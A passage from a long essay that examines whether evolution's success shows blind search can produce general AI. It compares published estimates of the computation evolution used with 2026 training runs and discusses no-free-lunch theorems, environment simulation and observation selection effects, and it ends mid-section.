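More recent experiments have used larger populations and neural networks. *What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?* (John, 2026) describes work at Harvard's Kempner Institute led by Aaron Walsman, with Joseph Bejjani as first author. Thousands of agents move around a grid, look for food and water, and reproduce if they find enough. One world has more than a million squares and 10,000 agents. The researchers set no goal and give no score, so selection happens only through survival and reproduction.

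When food and water were far apart, agents with good sensors reliably evolved to make long trips between them. In small worlds, useful behaviours sometimes appeared and then vanished because of early accidents or mutations that were harmful in the long run. Larger worlds were more stable because their populations could recover.

These agents evolved skilled behaviour, but John reports no learning within a lifetime. Walsman explains that agents change only through mutation, so an individual's network keeps the same connections for life. The experiment is therefore evidence that blind search can find useful inborn behaviour without an explicit target. It also shows that a larger world does not automatically select for learning. Walsman hopes larger simulations will produce something comparable to an octopus or a bird, but says nobody yet knows what this would require.

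### The distance to general learning

Avida and AutoML-Zero establish the weak conclusion that blind search can find simple learning algorithms, and can do so repeatedly. In Avida, the search started from ancestors that could not learn. The animal experiments show that selection can quickly improve learning in real brains once the ability exists.

The strong conclusion needs a very different kind of learner. The best Avida programs store what a couple of numbers mean. The delta rule can teach a single-layer network only tasks it can solve by comparing a weighted sum of its inputs with a threshold, which excludes even the parity of two inputs. Backpropagation is far more powerful, and modern AI depends on it, but AutoML-Zero found it in a tiny network on small tasks. People supplied the large networks, data and training objectives that made it powerful in practice.

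Running the same experiments for longer would not necessarily close this gap, because selection improves learning only as far as the environment rewards it. Chalmers needed about ten tasks to get a rule that worked on other tasks of the same simple kind, and nobody knows how many would be needed to select for learning language or science. The worlds would also have to be much richer, so they would take a lot of computation to simulate.

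Testing each candidate would also take far longer. Chalmers tested each rule with about 2,400 updates (20 tasks, ten passes and roughly 12 examples per task), so a whole run of 40,000 tests needed at most about 100 million. Pope roughly estimates that one person goes through 1.2 billion updates in a generation, 12 times as many as that entire run. Each of Chalmers's updates changed at most eight connections, while a human brain has at least 10^14.

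## How much computation evolution used

Natural selection tested far more candidates than any computer experiment has, and some of those candidates had billions of neurons. Premise 3″ of Shulman and Bostrom's argument requires computers to match the computation this took before long, so several researchers have tried to estimate it.

Published estimates of evolution's computation include both totals in FLOP and rates in FLOP per second, which are easy to confuse. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. A total is the amount of computation done, and a rate is how fast a machine does it. A computer that runs at 10^16 FLOP per second for a year performs about 3 × 10^23 FLOP.

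### Counting neurons

In a genetic algorithm, producing a new variant takes little computation, but testing it usually takes a lot, because the program has to run the variant's brain. Shulman and Bostrom therefore count neurons rather than animals when they estimate how much computation evolution used.

About 10^19 insects are alive today. Shulman and Bostrom assume each has 10^5 neurons, as many as a fruit fly, which is generous because most small insects may have only a few thousand. That gives 10^24 neurons, which they multiply by ten to account for small crustaceans, birds, reptiles, mammals and other animals. Before farming, there were fewer than 10^7 people with under 10^11 neurons each, so humans had less than a ten-millionth of the total.

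The cost of simulating a neuron depends on how much detail the simulation includes. Shulman and Bostrom imagine compressing a billion years of evolution into one year, so the computer has to run a billion times faster than life did. Multiplying their inputs gives:

| Model of a neuron | FLOP per second for each neuron | Speed needed to finish in a year (FLOP per second) | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
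| Groups of neurons treated as one unit | 1 | 10^34 | 3 × 10^41 |
| Very simple neuron | 1,000 | 10^37 | 3 × 10^44 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model, which tracks electrical currents through the cell membrane | 1.2 × 10^6 | 10^40 | 4 × 10^47 |
| Neuron divided into many compartments | 1.2 × 10^10 | 10^44 | 4 × 10^51 |

Shulman and Bostrom give the range as 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP per second. The upper end is correct, but the lower end should be 10^34. They may have subtracted the three orders of magnitude for the coarsest model twice.

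The slip affects Shulman and Bostrom's claim that a century of hardware progress would not be enough. In 2012 the fastest supercomputer ran at 10^16 FLOP per second, and ordinary computers had been getting ten times faster every 6.7 years. Another century at that pace would bring a supercomputer to about 10^31 FLOP per second, which just reaches the published lower end. The corrected figure is a thousand times higher, which makes their claim much safer.

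### Counting worms

The best-known estimate is by Ajeya Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra wanted to forecast when someone could afford to train it, and she compared the computation required with several quantities from biology, which she called anchors. The largest is the evolution anchor, the computation that all animals' nervous systems performed between the first neurons and modern humans:

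10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP per second for each animal = 10^41 FLOP.

Neurons appeared roughly 600 million years ago, or about 2 × 10^16 seconds, which Cotra rounds to 10^16. She uses a nematode, a tiny worm such as *C. elegans*, as her typical animal. Between 10^20 and 10^22 nematodes are alive today. *C. elegans* has about 7,500 synapses, so 10^4 FLOP per second allows each synapse slightly more than one operation per second.

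Worms can represent all animals in this estimate because large brains are rare. Today's 7 billion people, at Cotra's figure of 10^15 FLOP per second each, perform about as much computation as all the nematodes, but for almost all of evolutionary history there were no people. Insects matter more. If an insect neuron takes as much computation to simulate as a nematode neuron, Shulman and Bostrom's 10^24 insect neurons would raise Cotra's total about fourfold, which is less than one order of magnitude.

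At the corrected lower end, Shulman and Bostrom's figures imply 10^25 FLOP per second of evolutionary time, the same as Cotra's. The match is partly a coincidence, because they count about 30 times as many neurons as she does but assume about a thirtieth as much computation for each.

### Counting sunlight

Ege Erdil proposed an energy-based limit on how much computation evolution could have used. Ahuja and Schmidt explain and revise it in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*. The limit uses Landauer's principle, which gives the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. This minimum is proportional to temperature. At 3 kelvin, about the temperature of empty space, it is 3 × 10^-23 joules. Earth absorbs roughly 4 × 10^24 joules from the Sun each year, enough for about 10^47 erasures.

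Erdil then reduces this number in four ways:

- Earth's surface is at about 300 kelvin, not 3, which divides it by 100.
- Each FLOP probably took 100 to 1,000 erasures.
- Real physical systems use perhaps 10,000 to 100,000 times more energy than the minimum.
- Most of the energy had nothing to do with evolution, which divides the number by another 100 to 1,000.

Together these leave between 10^34 and 10^37 FLOP a year. Erdil's figure is about 10^36, or 10^45 over a billion years.

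Ahuja and Schmidt replace the theoretical minimum with human efficiency, which they calculate by dividing the energy a person uses by the computation the person's brain performs. Their upper bound for evolution is 6 × 10^40 FLOP if they count only the brain's energy and 2 × 10^40 if they count the whole body's. Their best guesses are about 9 × 10^37 and 2 × 10^37, respectively.

Efficiency alone cannot explain why these bounds are so far below Erdil's. A brain uses about 20 watts, so at Cotra's 10^15 FLOP per second it performs 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule. Erdil's reductions already imply a similar efficiency. At the brain's efficiency, all the energy that Earth absorbed in a billion years would power 2 × 10^47 FLOP. A total of 6 × 10^40 FLOP would then mean that only about one joule in three million went into computation, whereas Erdil allows one in 100 to 1,000.

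The smaller share is more realistic for nervous systems alone. Plants capture only about a thousandth of the sunlight, animals eat only some of what plants produce, and nervous systems use only some of what animals eat. Erdil's larger share allows for other processes that might count as computation, and Ahuja and Schmidt admit that they don't know which processes to count.

The energy limit also applies only to the computation that nature performed. As Ahuja and Schmidt point out, simulating a process can take more energy than the process does. For example, a computer uses a great deal of energy to simulate protein folding atom by atom, although the folding itself uses almost none.

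### Which inputs matter

Expressed as totals, the estimates compare as follows:

| Estimate | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom, corrected | 3 × 10^41 to 4 × 10^51 |
| Cotra | 10^41 |
| Erdil | about 10^45 |
| Ahuja and Schmidt, upper bounds | 2 × 10^40 and 6 × 10^40 |
| Ahuja and Schmidt, best guesses | 2 × 10^37 and 9 × 10^37 |

By far the largest uncertainty is the computation needed to simulate a neuron, which accounts for all ten orders of magnitude in Shulman and Bostrom's range. Estimates for the whole human brain vary almost as much, with Ahuja and Schmidt citing figures from 10^12 to 7 × 10^21 FLOP per second. The number of nematodes is uncertain by a factor of 100. The length of evolutionary history adds less than a factor of two, whether it is taken as 600 million years or a billion.

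The right figure depends on which details of a neuron matter for intelligence. If a neuron affects others only through the timing of its firing, a program can ignore most of the chemistry that makes it fire. Artificial neural networks suggest that a lot of detail is unnecessary, since they have learned to use language with units much cruder than the Hodgkin–Huxley model. That favours the lower estimates, around 10^41 or 10^42, although it doesn't prove that a crude unit can replace a biological neuron one for one.

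### What the totals leave out

All the neuron counts leave out microbes, which were the only life on Earth for most of the planet's history. Shulman and Bostrom report that 4 to 6 × 10^30 bacteria and similar cells are alive today. Even at one FLOP per second for each cell, simulating them would take about 500,000 times as much computation as Cotra allows for all nervous systems.

Shulman and Bostrom omit microbes because engineers can skip much of what microbes evolved. Computers run on electricity, so nobody has to reinvent the molecules that supply cells with energy. But Baum, whose count of creatures they also use, argued that some of the progress relevant to AI came before neurons. In his view, the organization of the genome is itself a valuable way to represent solutions for an evolutionary search. If he is right, a computer search that starts with the first neurons also needs a good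 genetic code for brains, which somebody has to design or search for.

Cotra mentions two more omissions. Simpler cells that preceded true neurons may have done some of the relevant computation, and in animals with very few neurons, simulating the DNA might take more computation than simulating the nervous system. Shulman and Bostrom think a proper test of a genome would probably include growing the brain, but their estimate of computation per neuron covers only the activity of neurons that already exist.

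How much these omissions add depends on how closely a simulation has to follow the chemistry. The blogger Meandering Moose assumed one FLOP per second for each of the 10^28 atoms in each of 10^10 human bodies, then multiplied by a million to include other organisms and their surroundings. Over 10^16 seconds, this comes to 10^60 FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt consider one FLOP per atom far too low and the factor of a million arbitrary. Nobody has shown that evolving intelligence requires simulating atoms, so the estimate mainly illustrates how quickly the required computation rises with detail.

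The totals include the neurons of animals outside our ancestry. Most animals that ever lived have no living descendants, and no insect is an ancestor of ours. Including them is reasonable because a programmer rerunning evolution could not know in advance which early worm would have intelligent descendants. The totals exclude the computation needed to simulate the animals' surroundings, and they are not adjusted for planets on which evolution never produced intelligence.

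### Why evolution was a wasteful search

Natural selection had no goal of producing intelligence, and much of it acted on other traits, such as those involved in the endless competition between immune systems and parasites. Animals that usually die young have little time to benefit from being able to learn. Shulman and Bostrom add that the delays from weak selection for intelligence accumulate, because each improvement spreads slowly and holds up the later ones that build on it.

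A programmer could reward learning directly and set tasks that gradually become harder. In the Avida experiments, trails with an easy start helped learning evolve. If the population got stuck at a local optimum, the programmer could also increase exploration.

Cotra identifies two further sources of waste. The size of an animal population depends on how many individuals its habitat can feed, not on what size would make a search most efficient. Natural selection is also very noisy, since a worm with an excellent nervous system may be eaten before it reproduces while a worm with a worse one survives by luck. A programmer can give every candidate the same tasks and repeat them until luck averages out. The tests could also be short, since judging a brain may not require simulating its whole life.

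By a rough calculation, evolution might have used 20 orders of magnitude more creatures than an ideal search would need to store the information in the human genome. The genome holds at most 6 × 10^9 bits. If 10^30 creatures have lived, which is the low end of Baum's estimate, selection stored about one bit in our genome for every 10^20 creatures. In theory, a search that lets the better half of its candidates reproduce can gain up to one bit per candidate. This doesn't mean that anyone could achieve such a reduction. Other species also accumulated information during the same period, and reaching the theoretical maximum requires tests far more informative than any that a programmer knows how to set for general intelligence.

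The savings are hard to estimate because they depend on one another. Suppose a programmer uses populations a million times smaller, with tests a thousand times less noisy and a thousand times shorter. Multiplied together, these changes could reduce the computation by 12 orders of magnitude. But small populations rarely produce useful pairs of mutations, and short tests can miss important abilities. Cotra thinks one such ability may be learning complex new skills over months or years, which selection may have favoured because animals lived that long. A ten-minute test cannot measure this ability directly.

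There is also nothing to calibrate against, since nobody has evolved human-level intelligence on a computer even once. Shulman and Bostrom therefore say only that the savings could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. The consequences of these three figures could hardly be more different:

| Savings | Left of Cotra's 10^41 FLOP | Left of Shulman and Bostrom's 4 × 10^51 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 5 orders of magnitude | 10^36 | 4 × 10^46 |
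| 10 orders of magnitude | 10^31 | 4 × 10^41 |
| 25 orders of magnitude | 10^16 | 4 × 10^26 |

If Cotra's figures are right, one of these results, 10^16 FLOP, is impossible. She estimates that a human brain performs 10^24 FLOP in its first 32 years (10^15 FLOP per second for 10^9 seconds), so 10^16 FLOP would run one brain for only ten seconds. If a search has to run even one brain-like program to maturity, it cannot save more than 17 orders of magnitude from a starting point of 10^41. Saving 25 orders of magnitude is possible only if evolution used an amount of computation close to the top of the range, or if intelligence needs far less computation than a brain uses.

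### Does the total predict anything?

Cotra gave a 10 percent probability to the hypothesis that training transformative AI with the algorithms of 2020 would take close to the evolution anchor of 10^41 FLOP. She gave 80 percent to hypotheses that required less computation and 10 percent to the possibility that even the evolution anchor was too low.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, rejected the whole method in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. As Ahuja and Schmidt summarize it, he argued that AI advances through new kinds of algorithm, and that those that produce transformative AI may look nothing like today's. The amount of computation one algorithm needs therefore can't be used to predict how much a different kind will need. The 1960s chatbot ELIZA, for example, matched phrases to templates, and no amount of extra computation would have turned it into GPT-3.

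Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022) illustrates the objection with a Victorian scientist who wants to predict when people will build spaceships. The Moon travels through space and ships are getting bigger, so he concludes that ships will reach space when they are as big as the Moon.

Evolution's total computation can still serve as an upper bound without being a forecast. Alexander asks whether it matters as anything except an extreme upper limit. If one method is known to work with a certain amount of computation, discovering another can only lower the amount needed. The analogy with the Moon fails here because evolution did produce intelligence, whereas making a ship as large as the Moon would not get it into space.

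This reply is good, but the total is an upper bound only if it includes everything that mattered, a computer can reproduce the process, and Earth was not exceptionally lucky. The reply also defends only part of what Cotra did. She gave a weight of 10 percent to the hypothesis that the computation required resembles evolution's total. That uses the total as a forecast, so Yudkowsky's objection applies. Marius Hobbhahn, another researcher, thought the weight should be 3 percent because evolutionary algorithms are so inefficient.

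Ahuja and Schmidt also report a different reply from Carl Shulman, who argued that progress in software has mostly depended on hardware, because researchers find good algorithms soon after they get computers powerful enough to run them. If so, amounts of computation do help predict when AI will improve, but his argument gives no special importance to 10^41.

Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) looks back at the dispute. The paradigm change Yudkowsky expected had not happened, and progress had continued to follow the growth of computation fairly smoothly. But Cotra's median date, around 2050, now looked much too late, as Yudkowsky had said. Alexander mainly blames her assumption that algorithms would become about 30 percent more efficient each year, when later data suggested that their efficiency was tripling each year. The evolution anchor contributed little to the error,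 since according to Alexander, Cotra's forecast would barely change if she had used only the anchor based on the human brain and tasks lasting hours to days.

### Training runs in 2026

The largest training run that the research group Epoch AI knows of is for xAI's model Grok 4, which used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. At Cotra's estimated rate of 10^25 FLOP per second, past animals together performed that much computation every 50 seconds.

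Many leading models needed even less. In December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that training most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP each, and in many cases far less. These included some that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The forum user backslashN notes in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that the figure includes training after pretraining.

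| Computation | FLOP | Share of the evolution anchor |
|---|---|---|
| One human brain, from birth to age 32 | 10^24 | 1 in 10^17 |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | under 10^26 | less than 1 in 10^15 |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 1 in 2 × 10^14 |

By late 2026, AI systems could do long software projects on their own and had proved famous mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades. In *The Epoch Brief*, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe a test in which the model GLM 5.3 broke into six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It developed the attacks by studying security fixes that had not yet reached users. So engineers built very capable systems with a tiny fraction of the computation that evolution's total would suggest.

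The comparison somewhat understates the computation engineers used, because it counts a single training run and leaves out earlier experiments, failed designs and the researchers' own thinking. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, gives a capacity for one site that works out to about 4 × 10^26 FLOP per month. A thousand such sites running for ten years would perform 5 × 10^31 FLOP. A million researchers, each with a brain working at 10^15 FLOP per second for 32 years, would add 10^30 FLOP. The total would still be about two billion times smaller than the evolution anchor.

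A straightforward rerun of evolution is far beyond current computing capacity. Lee's largest site would need about 20 trillion years to perform 10^41 FLOP. Epoch AI reports that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold each year since 2020. If that growth continued, a single run would reach 10^41 FLOP in about two decades. At the efficiency of a current AI chip, on the order of 10^12 FLOP per joule, that run would use as much energy as Earth absorbs from the Sun in 25,000 years.

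The success of AI in 2026 is strong evidence that producing intelligent behaviour does not require as much computation as evolution used, but it is poor evidence about what blind search can do, because engineers designed the learning algorithms and trained the networks with gradient descent. Gradient descent measures the effect of a small change to every connection, using about three times the computation needed to run the network once. A blind search that measured the same effects by changing one connection at a time would need as many tests as there are connections. GPT-3 has about 10^11 connections and took about 10^23 FLOP to train, so replacing its gradients in this way would raise the total to between 10^33 and 10^34 FLOP. Better blind methods would not have to test every connection separately, but nobody has used one to train a comparable language model from scratch.

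Engineers also trained their models on human writing, so the models learned much of what they know from an intelligent species that evolution had already produced. The 10^26 FLOP used for training doesn't include the computation it took to produce that species, and 10^41 FLOP is an estimate of that computation.

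## What the physical environment contributed

Cotra's estimate of 10^41 FLOP covers only the nervous systems of past animals. It leaves out the bodies they controlled and the world those bodies lived in, which nobody had to compute. That world helped evolution by testing every organism and by being regular enough for animals to benefit from experience.

### Free tests

When a fish with a slightly different fin swims, the water pushes back on the fin. A program that evolves swimmers has to calculate that push from the motion of the water for every stroke of every candidate. Tests in nature also run simultaneously, so a million extra fish don't delay the test of the first.

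Animals also evolved under real physics, which has no programming errors to exploit. Simulated creatures often evolve to exploit errors in a program's physics, for instance by twitching in a way that gives them energy from nowhere. When researchers build robots from designs that evolved in simulation, the robots often fail because the simulation differed from reality in ways nobody expected.

Engineers could avoid having to simulate physics by evolving robots in the real world. Shulman and Bostrom reject this as far too slow. Robots of ordinary size act in real time, so repeating important evolutionary developments might take millions of years, and the robots would have to survive and reproduce in the wild. A simulation can run faster than real time, but it has to compute the physics.

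### Why search works in this world

David Wolpert and William Macready's no-free-lunch theorems for search, published in 1997, show that all search methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem. A method that beats random search on some problems must therefore do worse than random search on others, by the same total amount.

Suppose three genomes, numbered 1 to 3, sit in a row and each either works or fails, which allows eight landscapes. A hill climber tests genome 1 first, then tests its neighbour, genome 2, if genome 1 works, or jumps to genome 3 if it fails. A contrarian also starts with genome 1, but jumps to genome 3 if it works and tests genome 2 if it fails. Each finds a working genome on the second test in four of the eight landscapes. Now suppose that genome 2 always matches at least one of its neighbours, which rules out two landscapes (works-fails-works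 and fails-works-fails). The hill climber succeeds in four of the remaining six, and the contrarian in only two.

The physical world is more like the second case. A wolf whose legs are one percent longer runs at nearly the same speed as before, so neighbouring genomes often have similar fitness. *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* gives the exact condition under which the theorem holds when some problems are more likely than others. Roughly, each landscape must be as likely as any other made by shuffling its fitness values among the genomes. The paper concludes that nobody should expect this condition to be met.

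But an uneven mix of problems is not enough to vindicate evolution. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, stresses that it tells us nothing by itself about which method to use. If only the two jagged landscapes in the example were possible, the mix would be very uneven and the hill climber would always fail. A method's expected performance is

Σ *P*(*f*) × *S*(*f*),

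where *P*(*f*) is the probability of meeting problem *f* and *S*(*f*) is how well the method does on it. The method does well only if it suits the problems that are likely to come up. The success of evolution is therefore evidence that mutation and selection suited the problems organisms faced on Earth.

Evolution is much weaker evidence about blind search on other problems. Wolpert imagines two professors, Smith and Jones, who design search algorithms. Even if Smith's algorithms have always beaten Jones's, we can't infer that they will keep winning without assuming something about future problems. Similarly, evolution's record shows that blind search can work in worlds like ours, not that it works on arbitrary problems. This restriction matters even if we only want AI that works in our world, because a programmer who evolves it in an invented world must first find out which features of ours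 made the search work, then include them.

### Regularities that make learning cheap

Smooth fitness landscapes help the outer search. The inner search, learning within a lifetime, needs regularities in what an animal senses.

A black-and-white photograph with a million pixels, each in one of 256 shades, can take 256^1,000,000 forms. An arbitrary rule for telling cats from dogs would need a separate probability for each form, yet neural networks do such tasks with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers. *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* (Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick, 2016) attributes this partly to physics. Neural networks can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible data, but the laws of physics also produce only a tiny fraction, and the two fractions largely overlap.

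One of their examples is a microphone that measures air pressure at successive moments. A model of the recording has to say how likely each possible sequence of readings is. For 1,000 readings, the number of parameters falls quickly as the model takes more physics into account:

| Assumption added | Parameters needed |
|---|---|
| None | unlimited |
| Only single readings and pairs of readings matter | 501,501 |
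| Each reading directly affects only its neighbours | a few thousand |
| The same rules apply at every moment | 3 |

The second assumption reflects the simplicity of physical laws, which combine only a few quantities at a time. The third is locality, meaning that things directly affect only what is next to them, and the last is a symmetry. Real sounds are more complicated, but an animal in such a world could learn from a short sample what would otherwise take far more than a lifetime of experience.

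Lin and colleagues also point to hierarchy in nature. Atoms form molecules, molecules form cells, and cells form animals. An image of a cat likewise results from a sequence of simpler steps, which determine things like the cat's posture and the lighting. A network with many layers can undo these steps one at a time. Lin and colleagues prove that multiplying 20 numbers takes more than a million neurons in a single layer, but only about 80 in a deeper network that multiplies two numbers at a time. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) similarly treats locality and the building of wholes from parts as the two key principles behind deep learning.

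In a world without such regularities, learning would be useless. Almost all possible data look like random noise, and cryptographers produce such data so that nobody can find a pattern. If a good cipher determined where and when food appeared, a better brain would not help an animal find it.

This explains why a fairly small brain can be useful, but not how evolution found one. Lin and colleagues study what networks can represent and how many neurons they need, not how quickly anything could learn the right connections. The senses also have to preserve the regularities in what they pass to the brain. Scrambling local measurements generally destroys their locality. The first layer of neurons in animal visual systems works on small patches of the scene, which helps only because the eye keeps neighbouring points together. Evolution therefore had to find bodies that preserved the world's structure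 as well as brains that used it.

### Rivals, prey and partners

Other organisms become harder to deal with as a species adapts, but the physics of water stays the same however well fish swim. Cuckoos, for example, lay their eggs in other birds' nests, and some host birds learn what their own eggs look like and throw out any that differ. This favours cuckoos whose eggs match more closely, which in turn favours hosts that discriminate more finely. Biologists call such mutual adaptation coevolution.

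Living in a group can have the same effect, because each animal has to predict companions about as clever as itself. Its problems therefore get harder as its species gets cleverer. Big Biology's *Cognitive plasticity* quotes Lewontin's view that natural selection doesn't depend on how well organisms solve a fixed set of problems, because organisms and their environments shape each other.

Coevolution also falls outside the no-free-lunch theorems. *Free Lunch or No Free Lunch* (2012) reports a 2005 proof by Wolpert and Macready that the theorems fail when, for instance, a group of chess players improve by playing each other to produce a champion. The original theorems assume that each candidate has a fixed score, but how well a chess strategy does depends on the opponent's strategy. So some methods of running such a contest are better than others, whatever the game.

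The proof doesn't guarantee progress. Three strategies can beat each other in a circle, as in rock, paper, scissors, and a population can cycle through them forever without improving. Many contests in nature also select for thicker shells or stronger poisons instead of intelligence.

If other animals did supply most of the difficult problems, evolution would be easier to rerun, because Cotra's total already includes the nervous systems of rivals, prey and partners. A simulation that runs all of them together would include those problems without any extra neurons.

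### Worlds that get harder in software

Programmers have used coevolution since at least 1990, when Danny Hillis evolved sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of comparisons that put 16 numbers in order. Without coevolution, his best network needed 65 comparisons. He then evolved a second population of test cases, which scored well when they exposed a network's mistakes. The best network now needed 61 comparisons, one more than the best human design. The mutations were random, so this was a blind search, and coevolution improved its result.

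In 2019, researchers at OpenAI used a richer world, training two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated room with movable objects. Without being programmed to do so, the hiders learned to build shelters from boxes, the seekers learned to climb over the walls with ramps, and the hiders then learned to lock the ramps in place before hiding. The agents learned by gradient methods, so the experiment shows what problems competition can generate, but not whether blind search could solve them. The same year, Rui Wang, Clune and colleagues evolved obstacle courses alongside two-legged walkers. Some walkers mastered difficult courses only after practising on other courses, and training them directly on the difficult ones failed.

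Stanford HAI's *How Bodies Get Smarts* notes that every animal's intelligence evolved together with its body, as in a spider that weaves webs with spindly legs. The Stanford researchers mutated simulated bodies and let each one learn to move. Bodies that had evolved in more difficult terrain were better at learning new tasks. This is direct evidence that a demanding environment can select for the ability to learn, although the researchers supplied the learning algorithm and selection changed only the bodies.

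All these worlds reward a limited range of behavior. Hide-and-seek offers only so many uses for boxes and ramps, and an obstacle course can get harder while still rewarding only walking. In nature, each new species can create a new kind of problem for the others. Even the Harvard worlds that John described, which set no explicit task, produced no learning within a lifetime.

### What a simulated world would cost

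Nuño Sempere, in *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report*, argues that rerunning evolution would require simulating both the environment and the neurons, because what a neuron does depends on what the animal senses. Even a program that plays the board game Go has to keep track of the board as well as run its neural network. Sempere doesn't know how detailed the simulated environment would have to be. His examples range from the video game Minecraft, which needs a computer capable of about 5 × 10^11 FLOP per second, to a model of the whole Earth as precise as current models of the atmosphere.

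Ahuja and Schmidt convert this range into total computation over the 10^16 seconds in Cotra's estimate. A computer running Minecraft would perform 5 × 10^27 FLOP in that time, and a weather supercomputer with a peak speed of 4.1 × 10^13 FLOP per second would perform 4 × 10^29. Either figure is negligible compared with 10^41 FLOP.

The weather figure is too high for what it describes, as Ahuja and Schmidt partly acknowledge. The machine took only 25 minutes and 4 × 10^16 FLOP to simulate a day of weather. At that rate, simulating 10^16 seconds of weather would take about 5 × 10^27 FLOP, roughly a hundredth of their figure.

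But both figures assume a single computer for the entire planet. Minecraft is designed for a few players, while Cotra's model of Earth has 10^21 worms. With one Minecraft computer for every 25 square metres of the Earth's surface, simulating the environment would take as much computation as simulating all the nervous systems in it. Each computer would cover about 50 million worms, with only 10,000 FLOP per second for each worm's surroundings. With one computer for each worm, the environment would take 50 million times as much computation as the evolution anchor.

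| Simulated world | Total (FLOP) | Compared with the evolution anchor |
|---|---|---|
| One Minecraft computer | 5 × 10^27 | 1 in 2 × 10^13 |
| One weather supercomputer at peak speed | 4 × 10^29 | 1 in 2.5 × 10^11 |
| One Minecraft computer for every 25 square metres | 10^41 | the same |
| One Minecraft computer for every worm | 5 × 10^48 | 5 × 10^7 times larger |
| One FLOP per second for every atom counted | 10^60 | 10^19 times larger |

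The last row is Meandering Moose's estimate. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* gives the result as 10^70, but its inputs multiply to 10^60. The post argues that the count shouldn't treat neurons as special, because evolution changes DNA, and a brain's activity matters to evolution only through its effect on survival and reproduction. The same is true of the heart's activity and events in the outside world. This fairly describes what happened in nature, but a programmer only has to reproduce the effects that decide which genomes succeed, and a crude model of a heart may be enough for that.

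Simulating the environment atom by atom would take far more than 10^60 FLOP. Molecular simulations usually advance in steps of about 10^-15 seconds, so even one FLOP per atom per step would bring the total to 10^75 FLOP.

The computation a simulation needs rises steeply with its level of detail. A weather model divides the air into cells. Halving their size in every direction produces eight times as many cells, and the program usually has to take time steps half as long, so the computation rises 16-fold. If a model with cells 10 kilometres wide needs 5 × 10^27 FLOP, shrinking the cells to a metre would raise that to 5 × 10^43, and shrinking them to a millimetre, about the length of a nematode, would raise it to 5 × 10^55. No other choice affects the total nearly as much. Simulating half the planet, or half the time, would only halve it.

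Jennifer Lin, as summarized by Ahuja and Schmidt, argues that a rerun of evolution needs not only a complex environment but also a wide range of possible brain designs and a way to connect each brain to the world. Making that connection means simulating the relevant parts of a body, such as its sensors and muscles. The program has to calculate what light reaches an eye and where a muscle contraction moves a limb. Lin expects virtual-reality technology to make this feasible, but thinks it could take a significant share of the total computation. She gives no figure, and any estimate would depend on how detailed the simulation must be, which is unknown.

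### Whether a designed world could be better

Shulman and Bostrom think it unlikely that general intelligence can evolve only in a world very like the one our ancestors lived in. They expect that a world designed to reward abstract reasoning and general problem-solving would be more efficient than one that also selects for fast reflexes or a highly optimized visual system. Many AI programs already operate in abstract settings, such as symbolic mathematics, that take very little computation to simulate.

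Progress in AI gives this reply some support. The rules of Go take almost no computation to simulate, yet DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to beat the best existing programs by playing against itself. Language models became capable of advanced mathematics by training mostly on text, without a physically realistic environment.

AlphaZero and language models don't settle the matter, even if we set aside their use of gradients. AlphaZero learned to master board games and nothing more general. Language models learned from text written by people who had evolved in the physical world, and Lin and colleagues expect human drawings, writing and music to be far more like the natural data that inspired them than like random data. Language models may therefore have learned many of nature's regularities from that text. A programmer who started from scratch would have to build those regularities into the designed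 world deliberately.

Nobody knows which features of the physical environment a simulation would need to include for intelligence to evolve. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours trying to identify the least detailed world that could produce intelligent life, and they gave up. One of their ideas was to simulate only as much detail as our most perceptive ancestor could sense. But microbes too small for any animal to see may also have influenced how intelligence evolved.

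They also noticed a deeper problem, that such an estimate would defeat the purpose of the evolution anchor. The anchor is persuasive because it describes a process that worked. A world that takes less computation to simulate might also work, but the evidence for that would have to come from a theory of intelligence instead of from evolution's success. Each simplification that reduces the computation therefore also weakens the evidence behind the argument from evolutionary algorithms.

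The designer of a simulated world could easily leave out something important. In the Avida experiments, for example, learning evolved only on trails with a predictable start. Pontes and colleagues discovered this by running hundreds of populations and changing one feature at a time. To do the same for human-level intelligence, researchers would first need a simulated world that produced it.

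## Why our own existence is weak evidence

Both versions of the evolutionary argument rest on premise 2′, that human-level intelligence was not hard for evolution to produce. Evolution's success on Earth is weaker evidence for this premise than it looks, and philosophers disagree about how much weaker.

### Hearing only about successes

In *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman considers the inference that echolocation is probably not ridiculously hard to evolve, since it evolved on Earth, and compares it with the same inference about intelligence. The inference about echolocation is sensible, because if it were that hard to evolve, we would not expect to find it on our planet. The inference about intelligence is suspect because of the observation selection effect. Any civilisation would find that intelligence had evolved on its own planet,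 even if it had evolved on no other.

What we can infer from evidence depends on how we got it. Bradley's *Four Problems about Self-Locating Belief* illustrates this with balls from an urn. Suppose that either 1 percent or 90 percent of the balls are small, with even odds. If we shake out a small ball through a hole big enough for any ball, the odds are now 90 to 1 that most of the balls are small. If only small balls fit through the hole, we would have got a small ball either way, so the odds stay even. Observing our own planet is like drawing through the small hole, because a planet without intelligence has nobody on it to observe it.

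Even the narrow hole tells us something, though. If a ball comes out, the urn must have contained at least one small ball.

### Ten rooms or a thousand

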